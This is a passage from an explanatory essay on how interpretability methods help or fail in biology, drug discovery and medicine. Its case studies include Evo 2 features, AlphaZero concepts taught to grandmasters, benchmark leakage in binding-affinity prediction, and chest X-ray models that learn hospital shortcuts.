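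Looking further inside Pleiades can't settle the question either, because the diagnostic network learned from the same blood samples and would have picked up the same artefacts. Researchers need samples from other clinics and laboratory evidence that the disease changes how DNA breaks. In January, Goodfire said that tests in larger cohorts were under way, and on its customer page it promises a publication on the experimental validation. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a paper on Pleiades at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, mentions tasks with DNA from blood in its abstract but makes no claim there about Alzheimer's. Both companies have an interest in the result, because Goodfire sells interpretability services and Prima Mente wants to bring the biomarkers to the clinic.

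A doctor may not need to know why Pleiades works if it proves reliable, but someone looking for a drug target would. The biotechnology magazine GEN, drawing on an interview with a Prima Mente co-founder, reports that the model detects early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89%, or 97% when it also uses protein markers. Pleiades is part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK.

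Researchers could have found the link with fragment length without examining the model's internals. Computing seven measures in 354 regions takes little compute, and cancer research had already suggested the idea. Interpreting Pleiades gave Goodfire a reason to try length before the many other possible signals. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage". Its usefulness depends on how often such readings are right, and one promising case is little evidence of that.

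### Known biology inside Evo 2

Researchers can check the first step, finding meaningful features, by seeing whether it recovers known biology. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a model with 40 billion parameters. They trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, without labels showing where the genes were.

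With researchers from Goodfire, the team trained sparse autoencoders on Evo 2's internal activity. Some features marked the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that code for protein, and introns, which the cell cuts out. Others marked sites where proteins attach to DNA to control genes. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* also describes features for the helices and sheets that proteins fold into, so the model had learned something about protein shape from DNA alone. Another feature responds just after a frameshift, a mutation that adds or removes letters so that the cell reads the rest of the gene in the wrong groups of three. The exon and intron features from the human genome also worked on part of the woolly mammoth genome.

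In each of these cases, biologists could label the feature because they already knew the biology it matched. Arc Institute led the project, and its *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features in bacterial genomes by how accurately they pick out known genomic elements. This method can't score a feature that matches no known element. Such a feature might be new biology, a quirk of the data or a by-product of the autoencoder.

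Brixi and colleagues suggest using features to find prophages, stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome, that nobody has marked yet. This would come closer to discovery. Each prophage found would be a new example of something biologists already understand, and they could check it by examining the sequence.

The researchers also described their results more carefully over time. In the preprint, they wrote that Evo 2 "autonomously learns" biological features. In the version that Nature published in 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, they wrote that it "learns representations associated with" them. Matching features to known elements can establish only an association. Arc Institute reports stronger evidence from its Evo models, in which researchers can control features to generate specific DNA sequences.

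They also learned a good deal about Evo 2 without looking inside it. They changed single letters near the start of a gene and measured how much each change lowered the probability the model gave the sequence. The effect was strong at the three letters that tell a cell where to start reading. After that it repeated in a three-letter pattern, as expected, since cells read genes three letters at a time. Similar tests showed that Evo 2 had learned the unusual genetic code of ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, but needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding sequence to recognise it. In all these tests, though, the researchers already knew what to look for.

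Goodfire has announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital and research group, to find biology that nobody has described. It hopes to extract new biomarkers from genomic models and to detect false correlations in them. The announcement is undated and gives no results, and it discloses that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

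The gap between what a model uses and what is true is much smaller in chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, so its training data came from the game. Anyone who doubts one of its ideas can test it by playing on from the position with a strong program. The harder problem is extracting the idea from the network and teaching it to a person.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers used probes to find familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. Probes can't find concepts that people lack, because nobody can label examples of them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that needs no labels.

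AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity z, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that at every step

v · z (preferred line) > v · z (rejected line)

A direction that passes this test represents something the preferred plan has more of throughout. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

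This produced many candidates, some of which applied only to a single position. To remove the useless ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to a weaker AlphaZero. They used a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters from earlier in training, that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. Only 2.4% of the candidates got through this stage. Those that did also had to pass a test of novelty:

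novelty = error when rebuilt from human games − error when rebuilt from AlphaZero's games

Here the researchers tried to reconstruct the concept's direction from the patterns of activity that each set of games produced in the network. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same positions, and finally solved new puzzles. Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four per concept at each stage, and wasn't told which concept a puzzle belonged to.

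In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move from Black, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which later let White sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White would have been lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

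In total, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. One improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while the one with the highest initial score improved only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Given that mix of rises and falls, the usual formula gives a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than reported.

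It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's moves may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for odd-looking ideas, though they think players at this level do that anyway. The researchers also trained the weaker AlphaZero on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less than when they used examples of a concept, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

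In this project, the researchers went from an internal feature to an experiment on people without forming a clear hypothesis in between. They describe the concepts but warn that the descriptions may miss some of their depth, and the grandmasters learned from examples alone. A chess player can use an idea that nobody has put into words, but a biologist would find this harder because she has to know what a feature refers to before she can decide what to measure in the laboratory.

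## Drug discovery: why a molecule is predicted to work

A chemist can test a molecule without knowing why a model chose it. She buys the compound, adds it to a dish of bacteria and sees whether they still grow. Ranking molecules for tests like this is a doing task, and a model is useful for it if testing its top choices turns up more working molecules than she would have found without it. Working out which part of a molecule stops the bacteria from growing, or how it does so, is a learning task.

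Chemists need both because the first molecule that works rarely becomes the drug. It may dissolve badly, break down too fast in the body or harm human cells, so they make altered versions until one has all the properties they want. Suppose a molecule has three parts and the chemist has ten options for each, which gives 1,000 versions. If she knows which two parts stop the bacteria, she can keep those and try only the ten options for the third. If she varies the wrong part, most of the ten versions will probably do nothing.

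Even when she knows which parts of the molecule to keep, she still has to find out how it works, such as which protein it blocks. Knowing this helps her anticipate side effects and guess how bacteria might become resistant.

### A class of antibiotics

The biologist James Collins and his laboratory at MIT had already used a model to find an antibiotic, halicin, in 2020. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* reports that the model was trained on measurements of how the gut bacterium *E. coli* grew when exposed to each of 2,335 compounds. The model was a graph neural network, which treats a molecule's atoms as points and its bonds as lines joining them. It gives each atom a list of numbers and updates the list several times using the lists of neighbouring atoms, so that the numbers reflect the surrounding structure. It then combines the lists into one prediction.

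*‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises the laboratory's next project, which aimed to find whole classes of antibiotics, meaning groups of molecules that share an active core. The team measured whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections, and whether it killed three types of human cell. They trained graph neural networks on each set of results and used them to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds. Keeping only compounds with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and properties that suit a medicine left 3,646, or about one in 3,300.

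To find out what the networks were responding to, the team used a search that repeatedly removes atoms and bonds from a molecule and uses the network to score what remains. A small fragment that accounts for a large part of the original score is called the "rationale" for the prediction. This is feature attribution by deletion, applied to the network itself. However, because the network was trained on whole molecules, its score for a fragment may not reflect what the fragment contributes inside the complete compound.

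The team computed rationales for 380 of the remaining compounds. *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, their full paper in *Nature*, reports laboratory tests of 283 compounds. The active ones were concentrated in the classes that the rationales had suggested. The team then focused on one rationale that two promising compounds shared. Both compounds worked against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, one of them reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold.

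The rationale identified the part of the molecule to keep, but researchers found the mechanism through experiments. Wong told MIT News that there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the bacterial membrane that the cell uses to make energy. The networks could not have shown this because they were trained only on chemical structures and whether cells lived or died.

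The rationales let the team sort compounds into likely classes before testing them. Chemists could also have looked for a shared core after the tests by comparing the compounds that worked, but this would have required several active compounds, and molecules share many parts that have nothing to do with their activity. Lynn Silver, an antibiotics consultant whose opinion accompanies the summary, thinks the system may well improve on random screening, but that is a fairly low bar. Showing what the rationales added would require comparing compounds chosen using them with the same networks' top predictions chosen without them, on the same testing budget.

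### High scores from the molecule alone

Many drugs work by binding to a protein, and chemists want to predict how tightly a molecule will bind before they make it. They express binding strength, or affinity, as pK, a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a tenfold difference. A scoring function predicts pK from the three-dimensional structure of a complex, the protein with the molecule bound to it. Researchers usually train scoring functions on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 complexes with measured affinities, and test them on the 285 complexes in the CASF-2016 benchmark.

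*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) compared every complex in the benchmarks with every complex in PDBbind. It counted two complexes as similar if their proteins had nearly the same shape, their molecules were alike and in the same position, and their affinities were within one pK unit. By this standard, 49% of the test complexes were similar to at least one complex in the training data. This overlap is called leakage, because the training data reveal some of the test answers.

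To test how accurate leakage alone could make a model, the researchers wrote a program with no chemistry built in. For each test complex, it predicts the average affinity of the five most similar training complexes. Its typical error was 1.517 pK units, or a factor of about 33 in binding strength, which is still competitive with some published neural networks. The program did almost as well when it compared only the molecules and ignored the proteins.

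Graber and colleagues then removed the training complexes that resembled the test set, along with many that resembled each other, and retrained several models. They also tried their own model, GEMS, without any information about the protein.

| Method | Typical error, original training data | Typical error, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of five most similar molecules | 1.539 | 1.711 |
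| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy had the lowest error of any model before the data was cleaned, but afterwards it performed only slightly better than the simple program. Another network, GenScore, lost less accuracy, with an error of 1.362 on the cleaned data.

The cleaning may exaggerate the fall a little. It removed near-copies of a test complex only if their affinities were close to the right answer, and kept the rest. A model that copies from the nearest example can therefore do worse on the cleaned data than it would if all the near-copies were gone. Still, the program's success on the original data doesn't depend on the cleaning. Neither does the success of GEMS when it was run without the protein and so couldn't assess how well the molecule fits it.

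Graber and colleagues argue that GEMS has a genuine understanding of the interaction because, after the cleaning, removing the protein makes its predictions much worse. This shows that GEMS uses the protein, but it could be using the protein and the molecule separately. Consider a model of the form

predicted pK = typical pK for this protein + typical pK for this molecule

A model that predicts binding by adding separate scores for the protein and the molecule contains nothing about how the two fit together, yet taking away the protein would still increase its error. It would also rank molecules in the same order for every protein, so it would be useless to a chemist who wants to block a protein in a tumour and spare a similar one in the heart. *Robustly interrogating machine learning-based scoring functions* suggests that existing scoring functions may have this problem. Baselines that used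 only biases in the protein and molecule data matched or beat five popular scoring functions. When the researchers fed those functions inaccurate structures, accuracy fell only to a certain level, because the functions could still identify the molecule.

Researchers had warned about the problem for years. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* describes models that memorise molecules and proteins, and a remedy that involves also training them on molecules deliberately put in the wrong position. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) had already published a cleaned version of the database in *Leak Proof PDBBind*. But leakage doesn't fully explain the models' performance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-learning scoring functions trained on complexes dissimilar to the test set*, found that machine-learning functions beat classical, hand-designed ones even when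 they weren't trained on complexes similar to those in the test set.

A biased model can still work well when a company is searching among close relatives of known drugs, because it is sensible to rank those molecules by which kinds tend to bind tightly. But the model reveals little about why they bind, and it may fail on the unfamiliar molecules that matter most in a search for a new class of drug.

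Researchers discovered all of this without looking inside a model, by deleting half of the input, writing a trivial competitor and checking the test set for copies. Inspection is more useful once the easy answers are gone and they want to know what a model relies on instead. In *PlayMolecule Glimpse*, Varela-Rial, Maryanow and colleagues (2022) displayed how much each atom contributed to the predictions of an affinity model called K_DEEP. They found signs of real chemistry, and also mistakes that they could use to improve the model. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* first filtered the data, then used attribution to check whether its scoring function picked out the contacts that matter for binding. A function that had learned only the bias would not be expected to give those contacts high attribution scores.

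### Changing the binding site

Another kind of model, called a co-folding model, predicts the shape of a protein and the position of a molecule on it at the same time. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. On a standard benchmark, it placed about 81% of molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position, roughly the width of an atom and the usual threshold for a correct answer. The predicted structure shows a chemist which parts of the protein a drug touches, but it explains the prediction only if those contacts influenced where the model placed the molecule.

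Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this on four co-folding models by altering the pocket of the protein CDK2 so that it should no longer bind ATP, a small molecule that cells use for energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the pocket hold it in place. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways. First they replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that holds ATP in place. Next they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. Finally they replaced each amino acid with one of a very different size and polarity.

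All four models left ATP in the pocket after the first change, to glycine. When the pocket was filled with phenylalanine, two models kept ATP entirely inside and the other two moved it only partly out, in some cases with atoms overlapping. After the third change, the models still put it in the original site. To check these predictions, Masters and colleagues ran physics simulations of the altered proteins. ATP was never bound after the second or third change, so the models were clearly wrong there. After the glycine change, it was bound 42% of the time, compared with 61% in the normal protein, so leaving it in place was not much of an error, even though that test looks the most dramatic.

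The researchers repeated the three changes with AlphaFold 3 on all 285 complexes of CASF-2016. More than half of the molecules it had placed correctly stayed where they were. This happened even when the model's confidence was high. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% were correct for the normal proteins, and 42% to 52% still had the molecule in its old position after the changes had spoiled the pocket.

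Changing the molecule gave more varied results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time, blocking the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its protein. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first methyl group, which the researchers treat as the expected response. In their own simulation, though, the sugar with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and it came out only after the second was added. Chai-1 therefore seems to have been too sensitive to the first methyl group, but it didn't respond enough to a change in ATP. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative groups with positive ones, which the pocket should repel, Chai-1 hardly moved the molecule.

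Masters and colleagues suggest that the models' predictions change so little because most co-folding models also use related sequences and known structures, not just the protein's own sequence. A protein with 11 changed amino acids still has the same related proteins, and information from those may outweigh the changes. Tests on altered proteins can't confirm this, since they show only what the models predict, not why. *AlphaInterp* examines how evolutionary information shapes predictions inside AlphaFold 3. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a similar result for proteins on their own, whose predicted shapes stayed the same after mutations that should have disrupted them.

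A model that relies on the wrong cue in a physically impossible protein may still make correct predictions for real ones. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) used previously unpublished X-ray structures of 551 molecules bound to a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19. Of these, 489 were clear enough to serve as a test. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed roughly 70% of the molecules correctly and Boltz-2 placed 53%, while DOCK3.7, a conventional physics-based program, placed 40%. The models did no worse on molecules unlike any in their training data than on familiar ones.

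Although the molecules were new, the models could have learned where molecules tend to sit in the protein's pocket, because up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier molecules for the same protein were public before the models' training data ended. The models also missed most of the unusual changes in the protein's shape. In 20 of the structures, a loop of the protein swings open by about 8 ångströms to make room for the molecule, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these. It found four of the 19 cases in which the protein's backbone twists, and predicted the twist in eight others where it doesn't occur. A chemist who wants to exploit such a movement would usually miss it if she relied on the prediction.

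Boltz-2 also predicts potency, and its predictions matched the laboratory's measurements better than those of any other method in the study. But they were uncorrelated with whether it had put the molecule in the right place (the correlation was −0.001). A chemist who takes the predicted position as the reason for the predicted potency could try to improve a contact that doesn't exist.

### Features in protein language models

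Some of the models that drug companies use can't give even a misleading explanation of their predictions. A protein language model learns by filling in missing letters in millions of amino-acid sequences, and it represents each protein as a long list of numbers. Companies use these numbers to predict which proteins would make good targets for a drug or vaccine. Nick Jiang points out in a blog post, *On the practical applications of AI interpretability*, that people can at least ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, though the reply may be unreliable, but they can't ask a model that produces no text.

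Onkar Singh Gujral, Bonnie Berger and their colleagues at MIT trained sparse autoencoders on ESM, a widely used protein language model, and published the results in *PNAS* in 2025. According to an IBM article on the study, the features were easier to interpret than the model's neurons in every layer the team tested. Some features matched known protein families or functions, and others matched broader categories such as sensory systems. The team used a language model to write a plain description of each feature.

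Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University reached a similar result in *InterPLM*. They found up to 2,548 features per layer of ESM-2 that corresponded closely to known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 neurons per layer. The features covered up to 143 concepts, while the neurons covered 15. Both groups compared features with whole neurons. If Cammarata is right that the positive and negative sides of a neuron often serve different functions, counting the sides separately might narrow the gap.

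InterPLM also found a feature that responded to a known motif, the Nudix box, in a protein whose database entry didn't list it. Another database did list it there, so the feature had correctly detected a motif missing from the first entry. This was close to a small discovery, but as with the prophages in Evo 2, it was a new instance of a familiar concept.

Gujral told IBM that being able to explain why a model favours a candidate might help a company justify spending money on it, and might also help the company discard unworthy ones. Neither study tested this. As with a successful probe, a feature that matches a protein family may play no part in a prediction about a drug target. To find out, researchers would have to trace the prediction back to particular features, as Goodfire did with Pleiades, and then test whether candidates chosen with that knowledge do better in the laboratory. IBM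 has an interest in the answer because it publishes its own biomedical models and expects transparency to help their adoption.

### Enterololin and its target

A laboratory can use a second model to predict how a molecule works, instead of looking inside the model that ranks the molecules. Jonathan Stokes, who led the work on halicin and now runs a laboratory at McMaster University, did this with an antibiotic called enterololin. *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* (2025), by Catacutan and colleagues, describes how the team tested 10,747 compounds and found that enterololin stops *E. coli* and its relatives but spares most other gut bacteria. Enterololin could help people with Crohn's disease, because ordinary antibiotics tend to disrupt their gut bacteria.

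Enterololin came from laboratory tests, and the team used AI to work out its mechanism. DiffDock, an MIT model that predicts where a molecule attaches to a protein, predicted that enterololin attaches to a group of proteins called LolCDE. Bacteria use LolCDE to move certain proteins towards their outer membrane, and they die without it. Parts of enterololin's chemical structure also suggested this target. DiffDock had scored 38% on the benchmark where AlphaFold 3 scored about 81%, according to Masters and colleagues, so its prediction was worth testing but was weak evidence by itself.

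The researchers grew *E. coli* until some became resistant to enterololin, then read their DNA. Most of the mutations were in the genes for two parts of the LolCDE complex. This is good evidence that LolCDE is the drug's target, because bacteria often become resistant through changes in a drug's target. Mutations elsewhere, such as in the pumps that clear a drug from the cell, can also cause resistance, so the team measured which genes the bacteria switched on and used CRISPR to make them produce less of the suspected target. The results fitted the prediction. In mice, enterololin suppressed a strain of *E. coli* linked to Crohn's disease when given with a second compound that helps it enter the bacteria.

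The team would probably have found the same genes without DiffDock, since sequencing the resistant bacteria's DNA reveals mutations anywhere in the genome. The prediction took a few minutes to compute and gave them an early idea of what to look for, but DiffDock itself remained a black box. Researchers can learn about the world from a model without interpreting it, provided its output is itself a hypothesis about the mechanism that an experiment can test.

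### When a mechanism can wait

Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. The US label for modafinil, a drug that keeps people with narcolepsy awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. The manufacturer had to show that the drug works and is acceptably safe. London's argument that accuracy matters more than explanation is most persuasive here, because a drug has to pass laboratory tests, animal studies and trials in people, none of which rely on the model's prediction. If a model picks a molecule for a bad reason, the molecule will usually fail, and an early failure costs little.

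Testing a drug candidate costs more at each stage. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) write in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that around 90% of candidates fail before or during the first phase of trials. Suppose ten of 100 candidates would succeed. If chemists could read the models' reasons and used them to reject 30 of the 90 failures and one of the ten successes, they would test 69 candidates to get nine successes, or about eight tests for each success instead of ten. But if the reasons misled them into rejecting four successes along with the same 30 failures, they would test 66 candidates to get six successes, or 11 tests for each, which is worse than ignoring the reasons. These rejection rates are illustrative, and no study has measured the real ones.

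Clinical trials can miss rare harms, just as a test set can miss a rare flaw in a model. Knowing how a drug works can partly make up for this. For example, a researcher who knows that a drug blocks a protein the liver needs can watch for early signs of liver damage. But she can learn how the drug works from experiments on it, so this is not a reason to interpret the model that found the drug.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, doesn't cover drug discovery, so it doesn't restrict how a company chooses its molecules. The guidance applies when a company uses AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company should first define the question and the model's role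 in answering it. It should then assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Finally, it should plan how to show that the model is credible enough for this role, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether they are adequate.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to decide which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose. The risk is high because the decision would rest on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. The FDA acknowledges that it can be hard to understand how such models reach their conclusions, but it doesn't require a model that people can read. Instead, it asks for detailed information about the data, the training and the tests. It also asks whether the test data were independent of the data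 used to develop the model, a question that would have exposed the leakage in PDBbind.

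## Medicine: finding false cues before patients are harmed

The case of asthma and pneumonia shows that new test records can share a flaw with the training data. A model that learned the flaw can then score even better than one that didn't.

### The asthma rule

Researchers found the asthma pattern in a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and often safer. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate method produced rules that people could read. One of those rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

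The rule matched the records because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

Testing on more of the same records makes the dangerous model look better. Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5% die after intensive care. Of 100 asthmatic patients in a test set, about five will have died. A model that predicts a 5% risk for each patient has a total squared error of 4.75, while one that predicts 20% has an error of 7. The hospital needs to know what would happen to these patients at home, but its records include hardly any who stayed there.

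The project's researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially prompt care, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change. This choice could reduce accuracy a lot. On one of the project's datasets, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network. London objects to this kind of sacrifice.

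### Reading and editing a curve

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the project's datasets to see whether a readable model had to be less accurate. It described 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom about 11% died, with 46 facts about each, such as age, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their preferred model was a generalized additive model with pairwise terms:

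g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and β0 is a baseline that applies to everyone. Each fj is a curve that turns one fact, such as age, into a number of points. Each fij does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. The function g converts the probability into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving, so that the model can add up the points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The training procedure kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model has 56 terms and a doctor could look at all of them.

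The age curve is flat at about −0.27 points up to age 50, crosses zero around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old therefore gets 0.62 more points than a 40-year-old, which multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.9, not counting the pairs.

Asthma has only two values, so its "curve" is a single step down. Suppose the step is −0.4 points and an asthmatic patient's total is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. If a doctor sets the step to zero, the total becomes −1.8 and the risk 14%. If she redraws it as +0.4, the risk becomes 20%. Neither edit changes any other curve. But she has to judge for herself how high to draw the step, because the records don't show how asthmatic patients do without intensive care. The edited model will also probably score worse on the hospital's test set, so she can't use that test to check her edit.

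Whether the asthma term needs editing depends on what the model is used for. In a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana called the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know what happens to patients under the usual care. He also warned that suspect facts must stay in the model. This is probably because a model trained without asthma can still learn part of the pattern from related facts such as wheezing, where it is harder to notice.

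Reading the curves turned up problems that the 1990s project had missed. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no patients in that range. Someone had apparently recorded every normal heart rate as zero. The age curve is harder to explain. Risk jumps at 67, perhaps because people retire and their insurance changes, and falls after 100, probably because there were so few patients that old. The curves can also change depending on which other facts the model uses, so a doctor should treat a surprising curve as a reason to investigate.

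Being readable did not make the model less accurate. The researchers compared it with two black-box models that combine many decision trees, both on the pneumonia data and on the larger task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUROC, pneumonia | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
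| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The pneumonia test set probably included about 470 deaths, so each of those scores could be off by about 0.02 and their exact order means little. The comparison also leaves out neural networks. The older networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would make them about as accurate as the additive model. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, describes the two kinds of model as equally accurate.

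The readmission model is much harder to read because it has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than go through them all. A false cue that affects only a few unusual patients could easily remain hidden in a model that large.

### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

An additive model needs inputs that mean something by themselves, like age or blood pressure. Single pixels don't, so researchers have had to look for false cues in medical images in other ways. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays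 from Indiana.

The score of 0.931 was suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore rank most pneumonia X-rays above most of the others without finding any pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays by hospital alone, the AUROC was 0.861.

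A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have stopped the network, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

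To check that the networks used the difference in pneumonia rates, the researchers drew new training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
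| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the networks did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. When the rates were unequal, the networks scored better at the original hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the columns is large.

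A hospital that trains a model only for its own use can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

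### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources perfectly separated positive from negative images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data collected the same way, with 408 positive images that came largely from scientific publications and more than 112,000 negative images from NIH. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

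The researchers then made heat maps to see which pixels had affected the output. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should, but others highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image or the shoulders. They also trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. In this kind of system, one network alters images while another is trained to distinguish the results from real ones. The first network changed how cloudy the lungs were, a genuine sign of disease, but it also often added or removed markers.

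Next they tested these cues directly by swapping the markers in one pair of X-rays, one positive and one negative. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison, only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. This is much stronger evidence than the heat maps because it shows what the networks do when only the marker changes.

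A second dataset was meant to be fairer because its positive and negative images came from the same Spanish region. Networks trained on it also did well on images from the same sources and badly on images from other sources. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They infer this partly from shortcuts that also work at new hospitals, such as the patient's sex, but they did not measure how much the networks relied on each shortcut.

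### Where heat maps fall short

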